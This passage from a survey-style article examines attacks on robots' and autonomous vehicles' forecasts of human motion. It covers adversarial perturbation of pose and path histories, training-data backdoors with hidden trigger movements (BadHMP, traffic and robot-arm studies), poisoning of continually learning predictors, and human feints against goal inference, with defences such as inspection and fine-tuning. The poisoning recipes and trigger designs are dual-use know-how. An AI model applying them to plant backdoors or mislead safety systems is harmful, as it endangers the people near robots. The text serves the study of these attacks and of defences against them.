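The size of the error is a poor measure of the danger, though, because the attack pushes the forecast in whatever direction increases the error most, whether or not that direction is dangerous. In one recording of a seated person, all four types of model predicted after the attack that the person would stand up. A robot acting on this forecast would probably back away, which is inconvenient but safe. Predicting that someone will stay seated when they are about to stand would be worse. A large error can even increase the clearance between the robot and the person, as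 it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

The attack worked better on gentle and repetitive activities than on vigorous or one-off ones. This matters for robots in factories and hospitals, since assembly work is repetitive and patients often move gently. The attack was weaker on 3DPW, a collection of indoor and outdoor recordings with more complex activities. The smallest increase in the results was 22%, for the long-input TrajectoryCNN forecasting one second ahead on 3DPW.

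The naturalness penalty made the attack somewhat weaker. Against a version of LTD trained for longer forecasts, the error at 400 ms was 212.6 mm without the penalty and 156.8 mm with it. The penalty also reduced the average disturbance to a joint's acceleration by 88%. The original and altered poses look almost identical as still images placed side by side, but Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the altered movement appears to shake when animated.

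Checking the predicted activity would probably not reveal the attack. At the smallest limit on changes to the measured movement, Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN mislabelled under 3% of the Human3.6M sequences that it had labelled correctly before the attack. Its forecasts of joint positions deteriorated much more than its activity labels did.

Changes to the newest frames caused most of the added error. Altering only the last two of HRI's 50 frames raised the error at 400 ms from 58.3 to 155.3 mm, close to the 178.2 mm from altering all 50. Altering the first two-thirds of the history had almost no effect. For LTD and TrajectoryCNN, altering only the last of ten frames raised the error from about 62 mm to between 102 and 104 mm. The models evidently rely heavily on the latest pose, so an attacker doesn't need to control much of the history.

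### Why accurate models were not the robust ones

HRI and both versions of TrajectoryCNN have the three smallest errors in the table before the attack and, at the smallest limit, the three largest after it. An ordinary accuracy test only measures how well a model forecasts movements that people make. The attack searches for the combination of tiny shifts that the forecast is most sensitive to, which people rarely if ever produce. A model can therefore do well on every natural movement in the test and still have large errors when those shifts are added.

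Duan and colleagues attribute LTD's relative robustness to its graph, which gives the model prior knowledge of how the body fits together and so limits how far a false shift can distort the forecast. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the graph's effect, because LTD also converts each joint's movement into a set of smooth waves before processing it, and TrajectoryCNN does not. HRI has a graph too, yet it was much more fragile than LTD with the same input length. The team attributes this to HRI's attention mechanism, which the attack can direct to the wrong part of the person's past movement.

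Naming the activity seems to have helped as well. At the smallest limit, Multi-Head TrajectoryCNN had an error of 110.3 mm, compared with 193.3 mm for the plain version with equally long input. At the largest limit, its error was still lower than the plain version's (279.4 against 382.9 mm) but well above that of either LTD model.

A longer input usually reduced the error, probably because it gives the model more genuine movement to work with, particularly when the person repeats a movement, as in walking. It also gives the attacker more numbers to alter. LTD's error fell considerably with a longer input. TrajectoryCNN's error fell slightly under the smallest limit on the attacker's changes, but under the largest limit it was 55 mm higher with 50 frames than with ten.

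### Other models, and a body that merely turns round

Medina and Loh (2024), in *Fooling Neural Networks for Motion Forecasting via Adversarial Attacks*, tested six predictors on Human3.6M, again with white-box attacks on recorded data. Like Duan and colleagues' attack, their main attack follows the gradient, but it takes ten steps instead of 50 and has no penalty for unnatural movement. At the higher of two settings, it could move each coordinate by at most 1% of the body's vertical extent. The table shows the resulting errors, averaged over a one-second forecast, and how far the attack actually changed the input.

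| Model | No attack (mm) | After attack (mm) | Average change to input |
|---|---|---|---|
| siMLPe | 67.5 | 281.1 | 10.7 |
| HRI | 66.4 | 264.1 | 11.5 |
| MMA | 65.3 | 250.8 | 11.7 |
| STS-GCN | 74.7 | 239.5 | 13.1 |
| PGBIG | 75.2 | 173.7 | 2.3 |
| MotionMixer | 71.2 | 84.1 | 0.2 |

At a setting ten times lower, siMLPe's error still rose from 67.5 to 131.3 mm, with an average change to the input of only 1.1. (The distances in Human3.6M are in millimetres.)

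MotionMixer looks by far the most robust, and Medina and Loh attribute this to its input, which is the displacement of each joint between frames instead of its position. Another possible explanation is that the attack changed MotionMixer's input about fifty times less than siMLPe's (last column), so the two models were not tested equally.

Results from a different attack, DeepFool, support that doubt. DeepFool approximates the model with a simple linear one to calculate a small input change that should affect the output. On Human3.6M, it raised MotionMixer's error by 43%, the largest increase for any model, with an average input change of 2.6. On two other collections, however, it raised MotionMixer's error by at most 1%, so it is hard to say how robust this model is.

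Duan and colleagues guessed that predictors built from plain layers of artificial neurons (MLPs) would be especially fragile because they have few parameters. siMLPe and MotionMixer are both of this type, but one did worst under the main attack and the other did best, so the type of network alone is evidently a poor guide to fragility.

Medina and Loh then rotated, shifted or rescaled the entire body instead of changing individual joints. Rotation and shifting preserve all distances between joints, so the person's movement is the same, seen from another angle or place. Most of the models still forecast it less accurately. STS-GCN was particularly sensitive to these changes. Rotation and shifting barely affected MotionMixer. The result for shifting is expected, because MotionMixer receives only displacements, which shifting does not change.

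Exploiting this weakness is easier than mounting the gradient attacks because it requires no knowledge of the model. A technician who enters the wrong camera angle, or a bystander who knocks the camera, could rotate every pose at once. In many cases, a simple remedy is to remove the body's overall position and orientation from live poses before forecasting, as Duan and colleagues did with their recordings. This would cancel out a uniform rotation or shift.

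These two studies tested predictors from 2019 to 2022, not newer systems such as Thumm and colleagues' 2026 cobot. Their results still show that the standard accuracy test can't reveal this kind of fragility in a model of any age.

### Making two walkers collide on paper

An attacker has far fewer numbers to alter in path forecasting, because each person is represented as a single point on the floor. Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, attacked six models that are supposed to have learned how pedestrians avoid one another. The models use each person's last eight or nine positions to forecast the next 12. The attack shifts one person's past positions by no more than 20 cm each, and succeeds if the forecast brings that person within 20 cm of somebody else.

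The attacker could aim for a collision with any neighbour at any future moment, and some collisions are much easier to cause than others. The attack starts by giving every combination of neighbour and moment equal weight. As it adjusts the positions, it shifts the weight towards the combination that requires the least change, and it stops as soon as the forecast contains a collision.

Before the attack, the models forecast a collision in 7.3% to 16.3% of test cases. Shifting the measured positions by an average of 3 to 11 cm raised that range to 59.1% to 89.8%. For Social-LSTM, the best-known of the models, an average shift of about 3 cm raised the rate from 7.8% to 89.8%. The tests used pedestrian datasets, and the people recorded in them did not collide.

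Random errors did much less harm than calculated ones. For the D-Pool model, random shifts averaging almost 20 cm produced collisions in 17.6% of cases, compared with 88% for calculated shifts averaging about 4 cm. Saadatnejad and colleagues point out that good camera-based methods of locating people are off by more than 20 cm on average. The calculated shifts are therefore well within normal measurement error, though such error is very unlikely to produce them.

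Shifts calculated for one predictor also caused collisions in another in 41% to 88% of cases, depending on the pair. An attacker without access to the robot's model could therefore calculate shifts on a public one and hope that the two are similar. The same shifts had almost no effect on Social Forces, an older model that uses hand-written rules to make pedestrians repel each other. It produced collisions about 1% of the time, but it is less accurate in normal use.

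If a robot wrongly forecasts a collision between two pedestrians, its forecast is wrong about where at least one of them will be, but the robot won't necessarily hit anyone. If a delivery robot predicts that two nurses will meet on the left side of a corridor, it may choose the right, where one of them is actually heading. It may also just wait for them to move on. Saadatnejad and colleagues did not connect their predictors to a robot's planner, so their collision rates don't show which response would be more common.

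### Evidence from driving research

Research on self-driving cars has gone further towards a physical attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) considers an attacker who drives another car along a slightly altered route, without tampering with the self-driving car's software. The self-driving car observes this route correctly but mispredicts where the other car will go.

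The attack can shift each position by at most a metre and must keep speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration within the range normally found in the recordings, so that a real car could follow the route. Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors on three driving datasets, with 100 scenes from each. The average error rose by 167%, and the error at the end of the forecast rose by 150%. In 62% of the attacks, the forecast was off by more than half a lane's width on average.

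A black-box attack worked about as well. It tries a group of candidate routes, observes the forecasts, and moves the candidates towards the most damaging ones found so far. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to the small number of possibilities. In one of their datasets, the attacker chooses only six positions on a flat road, which amount to 12 numbers.

Distorting a series of forecasts is much harder than distorting one. On that dataset, attacking a single forecast raised the average error by 239%, but attacking every forecast over three seconds raised it by 142%. Successive forecasts use some of the same measured positions, so the attacker can't tailor the changes perfectly to each forecast.

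Zhang and colleagues also examined how the car would respond. In one scene, the attacked forecast showed a neighbouring car cutting in when it was driving straight. Under the planning rules, the car would then brake at 12 m/s², which is harder than normal driving allows and could cause a rear-end collision. The team reproduced the attack in a simulator against Baidu's Apollo 6.0 driving software. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the vehicle acted on the false forecast and the scene continued from there, but no physical car was involved.

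For a robot, however, an attacker may want a particular error, such as a hand that seems to be withdrawing. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, showed on driving datasets that an attacker can choose the false forecast. Their white-box attack minimises the distance between the model's forecast and a path of the attacker's choice:

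$$\min_{\Delta}\;\sum_{m} w_m\,\lVert \tilde P_m-Y_m\rVert_2$$

Here Δ is the change to the past positions, *P̃* is the resulting forecast, and *Y* is now the path that the attacker wants the model to forecast, instead of the true path. The weights *w* are larger for later positions, since the attacker usually cares most about where the vehicle seems to end up. The limits on position, speed and acceleration are the same as in Zhang and colleagues' attack.

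The chosen paths were on average 0.9 to 2.7 m from the true ones, and the forecasts came within 0.03 to 0.28 m of the chosen paths on the weighted measure. The forecasts stayed fairly close to them even when the team added slight random noise to the altered positions, like the disturbance wind or a slippery road might cause. The attack failed to reach a more extreme target, which required the car to appear to travel much faster than its recent movement suggested.

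Calculating one attack took between 13 and 162 seconds on average, far too long to react to a moving scene. A shorter search took 4 to 39 seconds but was somewhat less precise. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could prepare altered paths in advance and choose one when needed, though this is untested. The approach might suit a hospital corridor, where people make the same few journeys every day.

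### Could anyone deliver such a change to a robot?

The pose attacks closely match what an intruder on the link between the tracking software and the forecasting model could do, since that intruder can write joint coordinates directly, as in the experiments. The intruder still needs to know the model, but much of that knowledge is public if the maker built its product on a published predictor. If the model is secret, the success of black-box attacks with cars is only weak evidence that an intruder could succeed here. Trial and error would have to search through 660 numbers for ten frames of 22 joints, compared with 12 for the cars.

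The intruder also has to work fast, because at 25 frames a second a new pose arrives every 40 ms, and the attack of Duan and colleagues takes 50 passes through the model. If the robot stores the poses it has received, the intruder can alter only the new ones. The test on the last frame suggests that this could still make a single forecast considerably worse. But the altered pose stays in the history for later forecasts, so the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues found with longer attacks should apply here too.

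It is also unclear why an intruder with this much access would limit the changes to 3 mm. Nobody on a ward watches the tracked poses for signs of tampering, so the limit only makes sense if software checks them, like the monitor in Thumm and colleagues' cobot that rejects unfamiliar movements. Such a monitor might detect the shaking visible in animations, or accept it as normal tracking jitter.

Deceiving the camera gives an attacker less precise control. The attacker would have to alter the image so that the tracking software misplaces many joints by the right few millimetres, in the right directions, frame after frame. Natural tracking errors would probably mask such small shifts. An attacker could instead aim for a coarse error, using methods from research on camera attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes patches that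 hide objects from detection software and an attack that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. It also describes an attack on software that tracks several objects at once, in which changes to a few frames cause lasting tracking failures.

These attacks target the software that detects and tracks objects, not the forecast, but a robot that loses sight of a woror confuses two people would still pass a false movement history to its predictor. The damage would then depend on how the robot handles missing people and sudden jumps in position, which the pose experiments did not test.

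A laser scanner might be easier to exploit than a camera, because shifts of 3 to 11 cm were enough to disrupt path forecasts. A bag or trolley held to one side might move a delivery robot's estimate of a person's position by several centimetres. Zhang and colleagues also cite driving research in which the experimenters interfered with the laser signals. With either method, the attacker would need to produce a calculated sequence of shifts, because random shifts of almost 20 cm had little effect.

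A patient or worker could not carry out the pose attacks with their own body, because nobody can move 22 joints independently by a few millimetres, 25 times a second. A walker could deviate by several centimetres at each step, much as the attacker's car could. But without the car's software control, they would have to memorise the route and reproduce it to within a few centimetres, at the right moment and with the right people nearby. A person on foot can mislead a robot much more simply by feinting.

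## Can a hidden trigger movement be planted through the training data?

An attacker who supplies training data can plant a hidden trigger, at least in tests on recorded movement. In *BadHMP*, Xu, Wang and Chang (2024) altered a tenth of the training recordings for two pose predictors. The predictors still forecast ordinary movements as well as before, but whenever the left arm made a particular movement, they forecast a future movement that the attacker had chosen.

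A backdoor attacker doesn't need access to the robot, or to know which model the maker will train or how. The attacker could sell poisoned recordings to the maker or publish them as a free dataset. Shifting live poses by a few millimetres, by contrast, requires access to the robot's software while it runs.

### How the attacker alters the recordings

Each recording in the experiment lasts three seconds. The model receives the first two seconds (50 poses) and learns to forecast the last one (25 poses). The attacker picks one source recording, such as a person walking, and uses it to alter many others:

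1. Rescale the source skeleton so that its bones match those of the person in the recording.
2. During the first two seconds, replace the person's left-arm movement with the source's, attached at the person's own shoulder.
3. During the last second, make every joint continue from its latest position along the path that the same joint takes in the source.
4. Put the altered recording back among the clean ones.

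Steps 2 and 3 correspond to these two formulas:

$$\tilde X_{j,n}=X_{s,n}+\big(\bar X^{\text{src}}_{j,n}-\bar X^{\text{src}}_{s,n}\big)\qquad\text{(left-arm joints, first two seconds)}$$

$$\tilde X_{j,n}=\tilde X_{j,N}+\big(\bar X^{\text{src}}_{j,n}-\bar X^{\text{src}}_{j,N}\big)\qquad\text{(all joints, last second)}$$

Here *X* is the original recording, *X̃* is the altered one, and *X̄*<sup>src</sup> is the rescaled source. The index *j* stands for the joint, *s* for the left shoulder, *n* for the frame, and *N* for the last input frame.

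In one example, a person playing soccer keeps playing for two seconds, except that their left arm swings like that of a person walking. Their whole body then moves like that of the person walking. A model trained on enough such recordings learns that walking follows this arm swing, just as it learns real patterns.

### How well it worked

Xu and colleagues use two measures, both based on mean joint error. Clean data error (CDE) is the distance between the forecast and what the person did next, on unaltered recordings. Backdoor data error (BDE) is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's chosen future, on recordings that contain the trigger. The attacker wants the CDE to stay the same and the BDE to be low. The table shows both in millimetres, for forecasts 400 ms ahead. CMU is a second collection of motion-capture recordings.

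| Model and recordings | CDE, unpoisoned model | CDE, poisoned model | BDE, unpoisoned model | BDE, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD, Human3.6M | 62.4 | 62.2 | 121.0 | 4.8 |
| HRI, Human3.6M | 62.9 | 63.0 | 119.9 | 5.3 |
| LTD, CMU | 44.4 | 44.1 | 120.2 | 5.0 |
| HRI, CMU | 43.0 | 43.4 | 122.3 | 4.1 |

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models do as well on clean data as the unpoisoned ones. Their predictions also match the attacker's future far more closely than they match real futures. The attacker's future is easier to predict because it is always the same movement, which the model only has to memorise, whereas real people do many different things next.

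Judging by the BDE of the unpoisoned model, the trigger moves the forecast by roughly 12 cm per joint on average. Ordinary errors can be larger, but the attacker also chooses the direction of this shift.

The attack also worked with smaller shares of poisoned data. With 2% of the Human3.6M recordings altered, LTD's forecasts came within 12.4 mm of the movement the attacker intended. For HRI on the CMU recordings, the distance was 30.1 mm at 2% and 8.9 mm at 5%.

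### Would anyone notice the altered recordings?

To check whether the altered movement looked natural, Xu and colleagues measured acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and bone length. On Human3.6M, the highest acceleration fell from 44.1 in the clean recordings to 43.7 in the altered ones, and the highest jerk rose from 72.7 to 75.7.

These checks are fairly weak. The maximum only shows that no altered recording is much more violent than the most violent clean one, so a jolt in the middle of a calm movement could go unnoticed. Step 3 can produce such a jolt because the legs may suddenly switch from the person's speed to the source's. It can also stretch or shorten bones, since it moves the two ends of a shin separately. The bone-length figures are 238.9 for clean recordings and 239.1 for altered ones. They are supposed to measure the change from one frame to the next,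 but in millimetres that would be 24 cm per frame, so they probably measure something else. Nobody asked human inspectors to pick out the altered recordings.

Repetition is another, more obvious clue. All the altered recordings came from a single source recording, so one in ten recordings in the dataset contains the same left-arm movement, apart from the scaling. Software that searches for repeated movements should find this easily, although an attacker could respond by using several variants.

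### Performing the trigger in person

The trigger is a bodily movement, so anyone who knows it could perform it in front of the robot without a login, a cable or any technical skill. A supplier could plant the backdoor by poisoning the training data and tell a worker or hospital visitor which movement to make, possibly years later.

If the attacker chose a future in which the person steps back, a cobot might move its arm into space the person still occupies. Xu and colleagues chose their source recording at random, so they did not test a future designed to be dangerous. They also did not test the attack on live people, on poses from noisy tracking software, or on a robot that acts on the forecast.

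The lack of live people in the tests matters most, because the trigger was an exact joint-by-joint copy of the movement used in training. A person could imitate it only roughly, and would have to fit it into the two seconds of movement that the model sees. The robot makes a new forecast with every frame, so 40 ms later the trigger has shifted by one frame within that window. It is unknown whether the backdoor still works after the shift. If it doesn't, the single false forecast would probably be over before the arm had moved far.

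Another gap is that the average CDE could miss accidental triggering. If one clean recording in a hundred set off the backdoor, the average would rise by about a millimetre at most, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between training runs.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, came closer to a live test. They attacked models that classify activities from sequences of poses, and designed their triggers to tolerate differences in speed, size and precision between people. The triggers include nodding and bending sideways, which a person can do during another action. In their example, someone mimes firing a gun while bending sideways, and the model labels it a salute. They also recorded real people with a Kinect V2 depth camera and report that the attack worked on those recordings.

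A model that picks a label from a list is easier to steer than one that outputs exact positions, so this is only indirect evidence about pose forecasts. It is more relevant to robots that infer people's intentions, which a backdoor might cause to classify a refusal as cooperation.

### When one person's movement changes the forecast for another

Path predictors often take neighbours into account, so one person's trigger movement can make the model mispredict another person's path. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) demonstrated this with cars. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues altered recorded traffic scenes so that whenever one car braked, another car's future path became a braking manoeuvre or a right turn. They then trained a predictor called Autobot on the altered scenes.

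Altering 5% of the training scenes was enough to plant the trigger. The unpoisoned model's forecasts were off by 3.5 m on average. When the trigger car braked, the poisoned model's forecasts were off by 6.7 m if the planted response was braking and 4.6 m if it was a turn. Errors on clean scenes rose by less than a metre. The attack worked even when the trigger car was behind the other car, where it should have little influence on the other driver.

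The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. A car's position alone (25 m ahead or behind) worked poorly because ordinary cars are often there too. Braking at a random position also worked poorly, and the model had barely learned this trigger with 10% of the scenes altered. Braking at a particular position worked well, but the forecasts still missed the attacker's chosen path by about as much as normal forecasts miss the true one, so the attacker had much less precise control than in BadHMP.

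Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, calculated the trigger car's path instead of choosing it by hand, and disguised it by bending the recorded road to match. They prepared the attack on one model and used it against another. When they altered 5% of the training data for the predictor HiVT, the trigger added more than a metre to the average error in 91% of cases.

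In a hospital, a comparable trigger might be a visitor's slowing down a few steps behind a nurse, which would cause a delivery robot to forecast that the nurse will turn. This example is a guess, because both studies used only recorded traffic. Pedestrians change speed more freely than cars, which could make it harder to find a movement rare enough to serve as a trigger.

### Backdoors in the arm's own controller

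Researchers have planted a different kind of backdoor in physical robots, one that affects the robot's own movement and involves no forecast of people. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6, to sort screws and pack parts by imitating human demonstrations. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, so that the arm would drop an item whenever a certain everyday object lay at the edge of the camera's view.

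The arms completed 37 of 40 runs without the object and made the planned mistake in 36 of 40 runs with it. The movements stayed within the arms' limits on speed and force, so a safety system that checks only those limits would not have flagged them.

The team's defence checks for the trigger while the robot is working. It uses clean demonstrations to learn which parts of the image matter for the task. If the controller focuses unusually strongly on something outside those parts, the defence blots it out before the image reaches the controller. The paper reports that the arm completed the task in all five sorting runs with the trigger present, but it also lists one successful attack. It doesn't explain how five runs produced six outcomes. When the controller was retrained on clean data instead, the arm dropped the screw in three or four of five runs and never completed the task. The defence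 had little effect on speed. In ten minutes, the arm completed 32 cycles with the defence and 31 without it on a desktop graphics card, and 29 with it and 32 without it on a small onboard computer.

This defence would not work against BadHMP. It can mask a background object because the robot arm can do its task without it, but a forecasting model needs the person's arm movements as input. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger placed on the task objects could also get past the defence.

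An attacker may need to alter only a few demonstrations. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), three poisoned demonstrations, about 1% of the data, cut an open-source robot controller's success rate to zero whenever its instructions contained a trigger word. The robot still moved in roughly the right direction, but too imprecisely to finish the task.

### Removing a backdoor, or finding the poisoned data

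Xu and colleagues tested one defence, fine-tuning, in which the maker trains the poisoned model further on clean recordings. They assumed that the maker still had 30% of the original clean data, and they trained the model for another 30 rounds. LTD's BDE at 400 ms rose from 4.8 to 20.3 mm, but the forecasts were still about six times closer to the attacker's future than those of an unpoisoned model. This defence also requires the maker to know which recordings are clean.

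Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried limiting the influence of unusual recordings during training and adding noise to what the model learned from them. This reduced the attack's success rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points. They suggest that the altered scenes were too realistic to stand out. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), which deals with self-driving software, reports that a similar defence also worked poorly, but that smoothing the recorded paths helped somewhat.

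Messaoud and colleagues tested three other defences:

- Checking for paths that leave the road exposed the right-turn backdoor, because such paths rose from 5% to 9% of the total when 10% of the scenes were altered. It did not expose the braking backdoor, since a braking car stays on the road.
- Hiding parts of the scene during training weakened the backdoor when the attacker had altered 10% of the data, but did not remove it completely.
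- Sorting the recorded futures into groups of similar paths reduced the number that a person had to inspect to under 200, with a 99% chance of finding at least one poisoned example.

The 2023 version of the paper calls the grouping method promising, but the abstract of the 2024 conference version says that none of the three methods beats inspecting random samples. Random inspection is hard to beat because it needs few samples. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the chance that *n* random ones are all clean is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 1% at *n* = 90. At 2%, the poisoning rate that sufficed for BadHMP, inspecting 228 recordings would bring the chance below 1%.

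A maker could inspect that many recordings in a day or two, so inspection seems the most practical defence at present. It works only if the inspector can spot a poisoned recording by looking at it, which is plausible when a soccer player abruptly starts walking but less so for a subtler attack. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack in which the supplier's data looks safe and passes the checks. The harm appears only after the maker uses the data to train a world model, a simulator that the robot then learns from. Tracking where each recording came from would at least narrow the search for the poisoned data.

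### Robots that keep learning from their users

Some predictors continue to learn after installation, which gives the user a way to influence the model without supplying any training data beforehand. Abuduweili, Li and Liu (2019), in *Adaptable Human Intention and Trajectory Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained a neural network on one person making a birthday card and let it adapt to a second person. It forecast the position of the right wrist. After each movement, the software compared the forecast with what the person had done and corrected the network's weights:

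$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+K_t\,(Y_t-\hat Y_t)$$

Here θ is the set of weights, *Y* is the true movement and *Ŷ* is the forecast. *K* determines how much each weight changes in response to the error. Adaptation reduced the mean squared error for the second person by 28% and raised the accuracy of the inferred intentions from 93.0% to 94.6%. Adapting predictors were also more accurate than fixed ones in the robot trials of Zhao and colleagues.

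The formula changes the model after every error, whether the person moves unusually out of habit or on purpose. A worker could therefore withdraw their hand early after every reach until the model predicts it, and then leave it in place. Every measurement would be genuine, so there would be no altered recordings to find.

The time needed to shift the forecasts depends on how quickly the model forgets past errors. Abuduweili and colleagues set a "forgetting factor" of 0.999, which means that an error loses half its weight after about 690 updates. They measured 0.3 seconds per update when adapting the network's larger layers, so 690 updates would take about three and a half minutes. A user might need only minutes to shift the forecasts, but a few minutes of normal work would largely undo the change. A robot that learns more slowly would be harder to corrupt but would take longer to recover,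 perhaps long enough for the next person on the shift to receive the wrong forecasts.

No one seems to have published a test of this on a robot that forecasts movement. Abuduweili and colleagues did not include a hostile user and had not yet connected their predictor to a robot. Research on other kinds of AI does address the problem. *PACOL* (2023) covers poisoning attacks on models that learn continually. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a system that learns from conversations with its users, and acknowledges that a malicious user could teach it harmful behaviour.

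The chatbot *BlenderBot 3* (2022) suggests a possible defence. Its developers wanted it to learn from helpful users but not from trolls, and found that it worked best to judge each user's contributions together instead of one message at a time. A cobot with a fixed crew could do something similar by keeping a separate model for each worker and comparing it with the others, so that a worker who misled the robot would mainly corrupt the forecasts of their own movement. A delivery robot in a public corridor usually can't tell who is walking past, so it couldn't keep a separate model for each person.

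## Can people exploit a robot simply by how they move, and do they?

People can exploit a robot through movement alone in at least two ways. They can start towards one place and then go to another, so that the robot plans for the wrong destination. If the robot always gives way, they can keep walking and make it wait. It is less clear how often people do this, because most people whom researchers have watched around robots in public step aside.

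Forecasting lets both tactics work from further away. A worker has to enter an ordinary stop zone to halt a cobot, but a robot that forecasts movement may brake or change course for someone who is only heading its way and can still turn round.

### How a feint changes the forecast

One common way to infer where somebody is going is to compare how well their movement suits each possible destination. If a nurse's route is direct for the stockroom but a detour for the lift, the stockroom becomes more likely. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), which is about software that hides its goals, starts from this kind of rule. A typical version is

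$$P(g\mid\text{movement})=\frac{P(g)\,e^{-\beta w_g}}{\sum_h P(h)\,e^{-\beta w_h}}$$

Here *P(g)* is the probability of destination *g* before the person moves, and the sum covers every possible destination *h*. The waste, *w*, is the distance walked so far plus the shortest remaining distance to the destination, minus the shortest distance from the starting point to the destination. The sensitivity, β, sets how strongly each wasted metre counts against a destination.

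Suppose that a worker stands midway between a parts rack and a tool trolley, and that a cobot restocks whichever of the two the worker isn't using. Both destinations start at 0.50, and β is 4 per metre. The worker takes a 25 cm step towards the rack. This wastes nothing if the rack is the destination, but if it is the trolley, the worker has to walk back over the same 25 cm, which makes a waste of 0.5 m. The probability of the rack is now

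$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4\times 0.5}}\approx 0.88$$

The arm sets off for the trolley, and the worker turns round and goes there too.

This feint works only briefly. The distance already walked counts equally against both destinations, so their relative probabilities depend only on where the worker is now. Once the worker has stepped back to the middle, the probabilities are equal again, and another 25 cm towards the trolley raises the trolley's probability to 0.88. At a normal walking speed of about 1.4 metres per second, each of these steps takes less than 0.2 seconds, so a robot that keeps updating its plan would barely have started to move.

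Lowering the sensitivity, β, makes the robot harder to fool, but a worker who really is going to the rack then has to walk further before the robot responds. With a β of 1 per metre, the same step raises the robot's estimated probability that the worker is going to the rack to only 0.62.

A feint lasts much longer when the destinations lie in nearly the same direction. If two doors are about 10 m down a corridor and 2 m apart, a visitor can walk 8 m straight towards the left door, then turn to the right one. The detour adds only 0.67 m to the walk, but at the turn, the left door's predicted probability is 0.94 (with β back at 4). The two doors become equally probable only when the visitor is equally far from both, 1.2 m after the turn and 1.5 m from the right door. A delivery robot waiting beside that door would then have about a second to react.

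*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* summarises work by Masters and Sardina, who define the last deceptive point as the place beyond which the true destination is always the most probable. They also show that every destination has a radius within which deception is no longer worthwhile and the deceiver should go straight to it.

A worker's habits can mislead the robot, just as a feint can. If a worker has gone to the rack nine times out of ten, the robot may start by giving the rack a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.50. The worker can then walk straight towards the trolley for about 27 cm before the two destinations become equally likely in the robot's forecast. This movement shows the worker's true destination, so any deception happened in the trips to the rack over the previous days.

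It is unclear how well these calculations carry over to neural networks, which don't apply the formula explicitly. The pose predictors that Duan and colleagues attacked relied heavily on the latest frames, so an abrupt real movement might sway them similarly. However, the researchers altered recordings and did not test people feinting.

### What research on deceptive movement adds

Planning researchers have studied such deception for years, mostly with software agents as the deceivers. An agent can hide its true goal without suggesting a false one. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) defines goal obfuscation as choosing actions that fit the true goal and several decoys equally well. A person could do this to a delivery robot by walking down the middle of a corridor. If the robot waits until it is sure which side is free, it may never set off.

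Staying out of sight can work better than a feint. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), an agent plans a route that reveals its goal to one observer and hides it from another. In one example, an agent using a decoy strategy passed briefly through the second observer's field of view, which led that observer to infer the wrong goal. An agent that avoided this field of view entirely did better on the paper's measures. The equivalent for a person would be to approach a robot from a side its cameras don't cover, so that it has no movement to forecast.

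*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) points out that most of this literature assumes the observer only watches, and then drops that assumption. A robot in a corridor can move to one side to make one of a person's possible routes longer, and the person's response may reveal where they are going. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider an observer that learns from earlier encounters. A ward robot that met the same staff every day could in principle learn who tends to change direction, though the staff could also learn what the robot has learned to predict.

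The "adversarial" handover that Laplaza and colleagues recorded is the closest thing to a feint in the robot experiments described so far. Their volunteers were told to perform it, so the recordings don't show that anyone would do it unprompted.

### When the robot always gives way

A person may be able to get priority over a robot without deceiving it. If the robot stops whenever someone is in its path, people can learn to step in front of it whenever they like, which gives a bystander a reliable way to hold up a delivery. In a busy place, the robot may hardly move at all, even if nobody means to obstruct it. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem.

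Sequential Chicken is a mathematical model of this contest, named after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) applies it to a pedestrian and a vehicle whose paths cross. The model divides each path into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Each player does better by passing the crossing point quickly, but both receive a large penalty if they arrive together.

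The model measures everything in seconds, including the penalty, so it effectively asks how much time a person would give up to avoid a collision. If the vehicle is *y* squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is *x* squares away on turn *t*, the value of their position is

$$V_t(y,x)=\underset{a,b\in\{1,2\}}{\operatorname{Nash}}\;V_{t+1}(y-a,\;x-b)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of squares that the vehicle and the pedestrian move. Each can move slowly or fast, so four positions can follow. "Nash" stands for the result each player can expect at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing strategy alone. A computer can solve the equation by working backwards from the positions where one of them has passed or they have collided.

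The solution gives each player a probability of slowing down, which is low far from the crossing point and rises towards one half as they approach, but some chance always remains that neither yields. Once only one player slows down, the contest is over and the other goes first.

A single decision is enough to show why that small remaining chance matters. Suppose that waiting costs a person 3 units and contact with the robot costs 300. If the robot fails to yield with probability *p*, pushing ahead costs 300*p* on average, and waiting always costs 3. The two are equal when

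$$p=\frac{3}{300}=0.01$$

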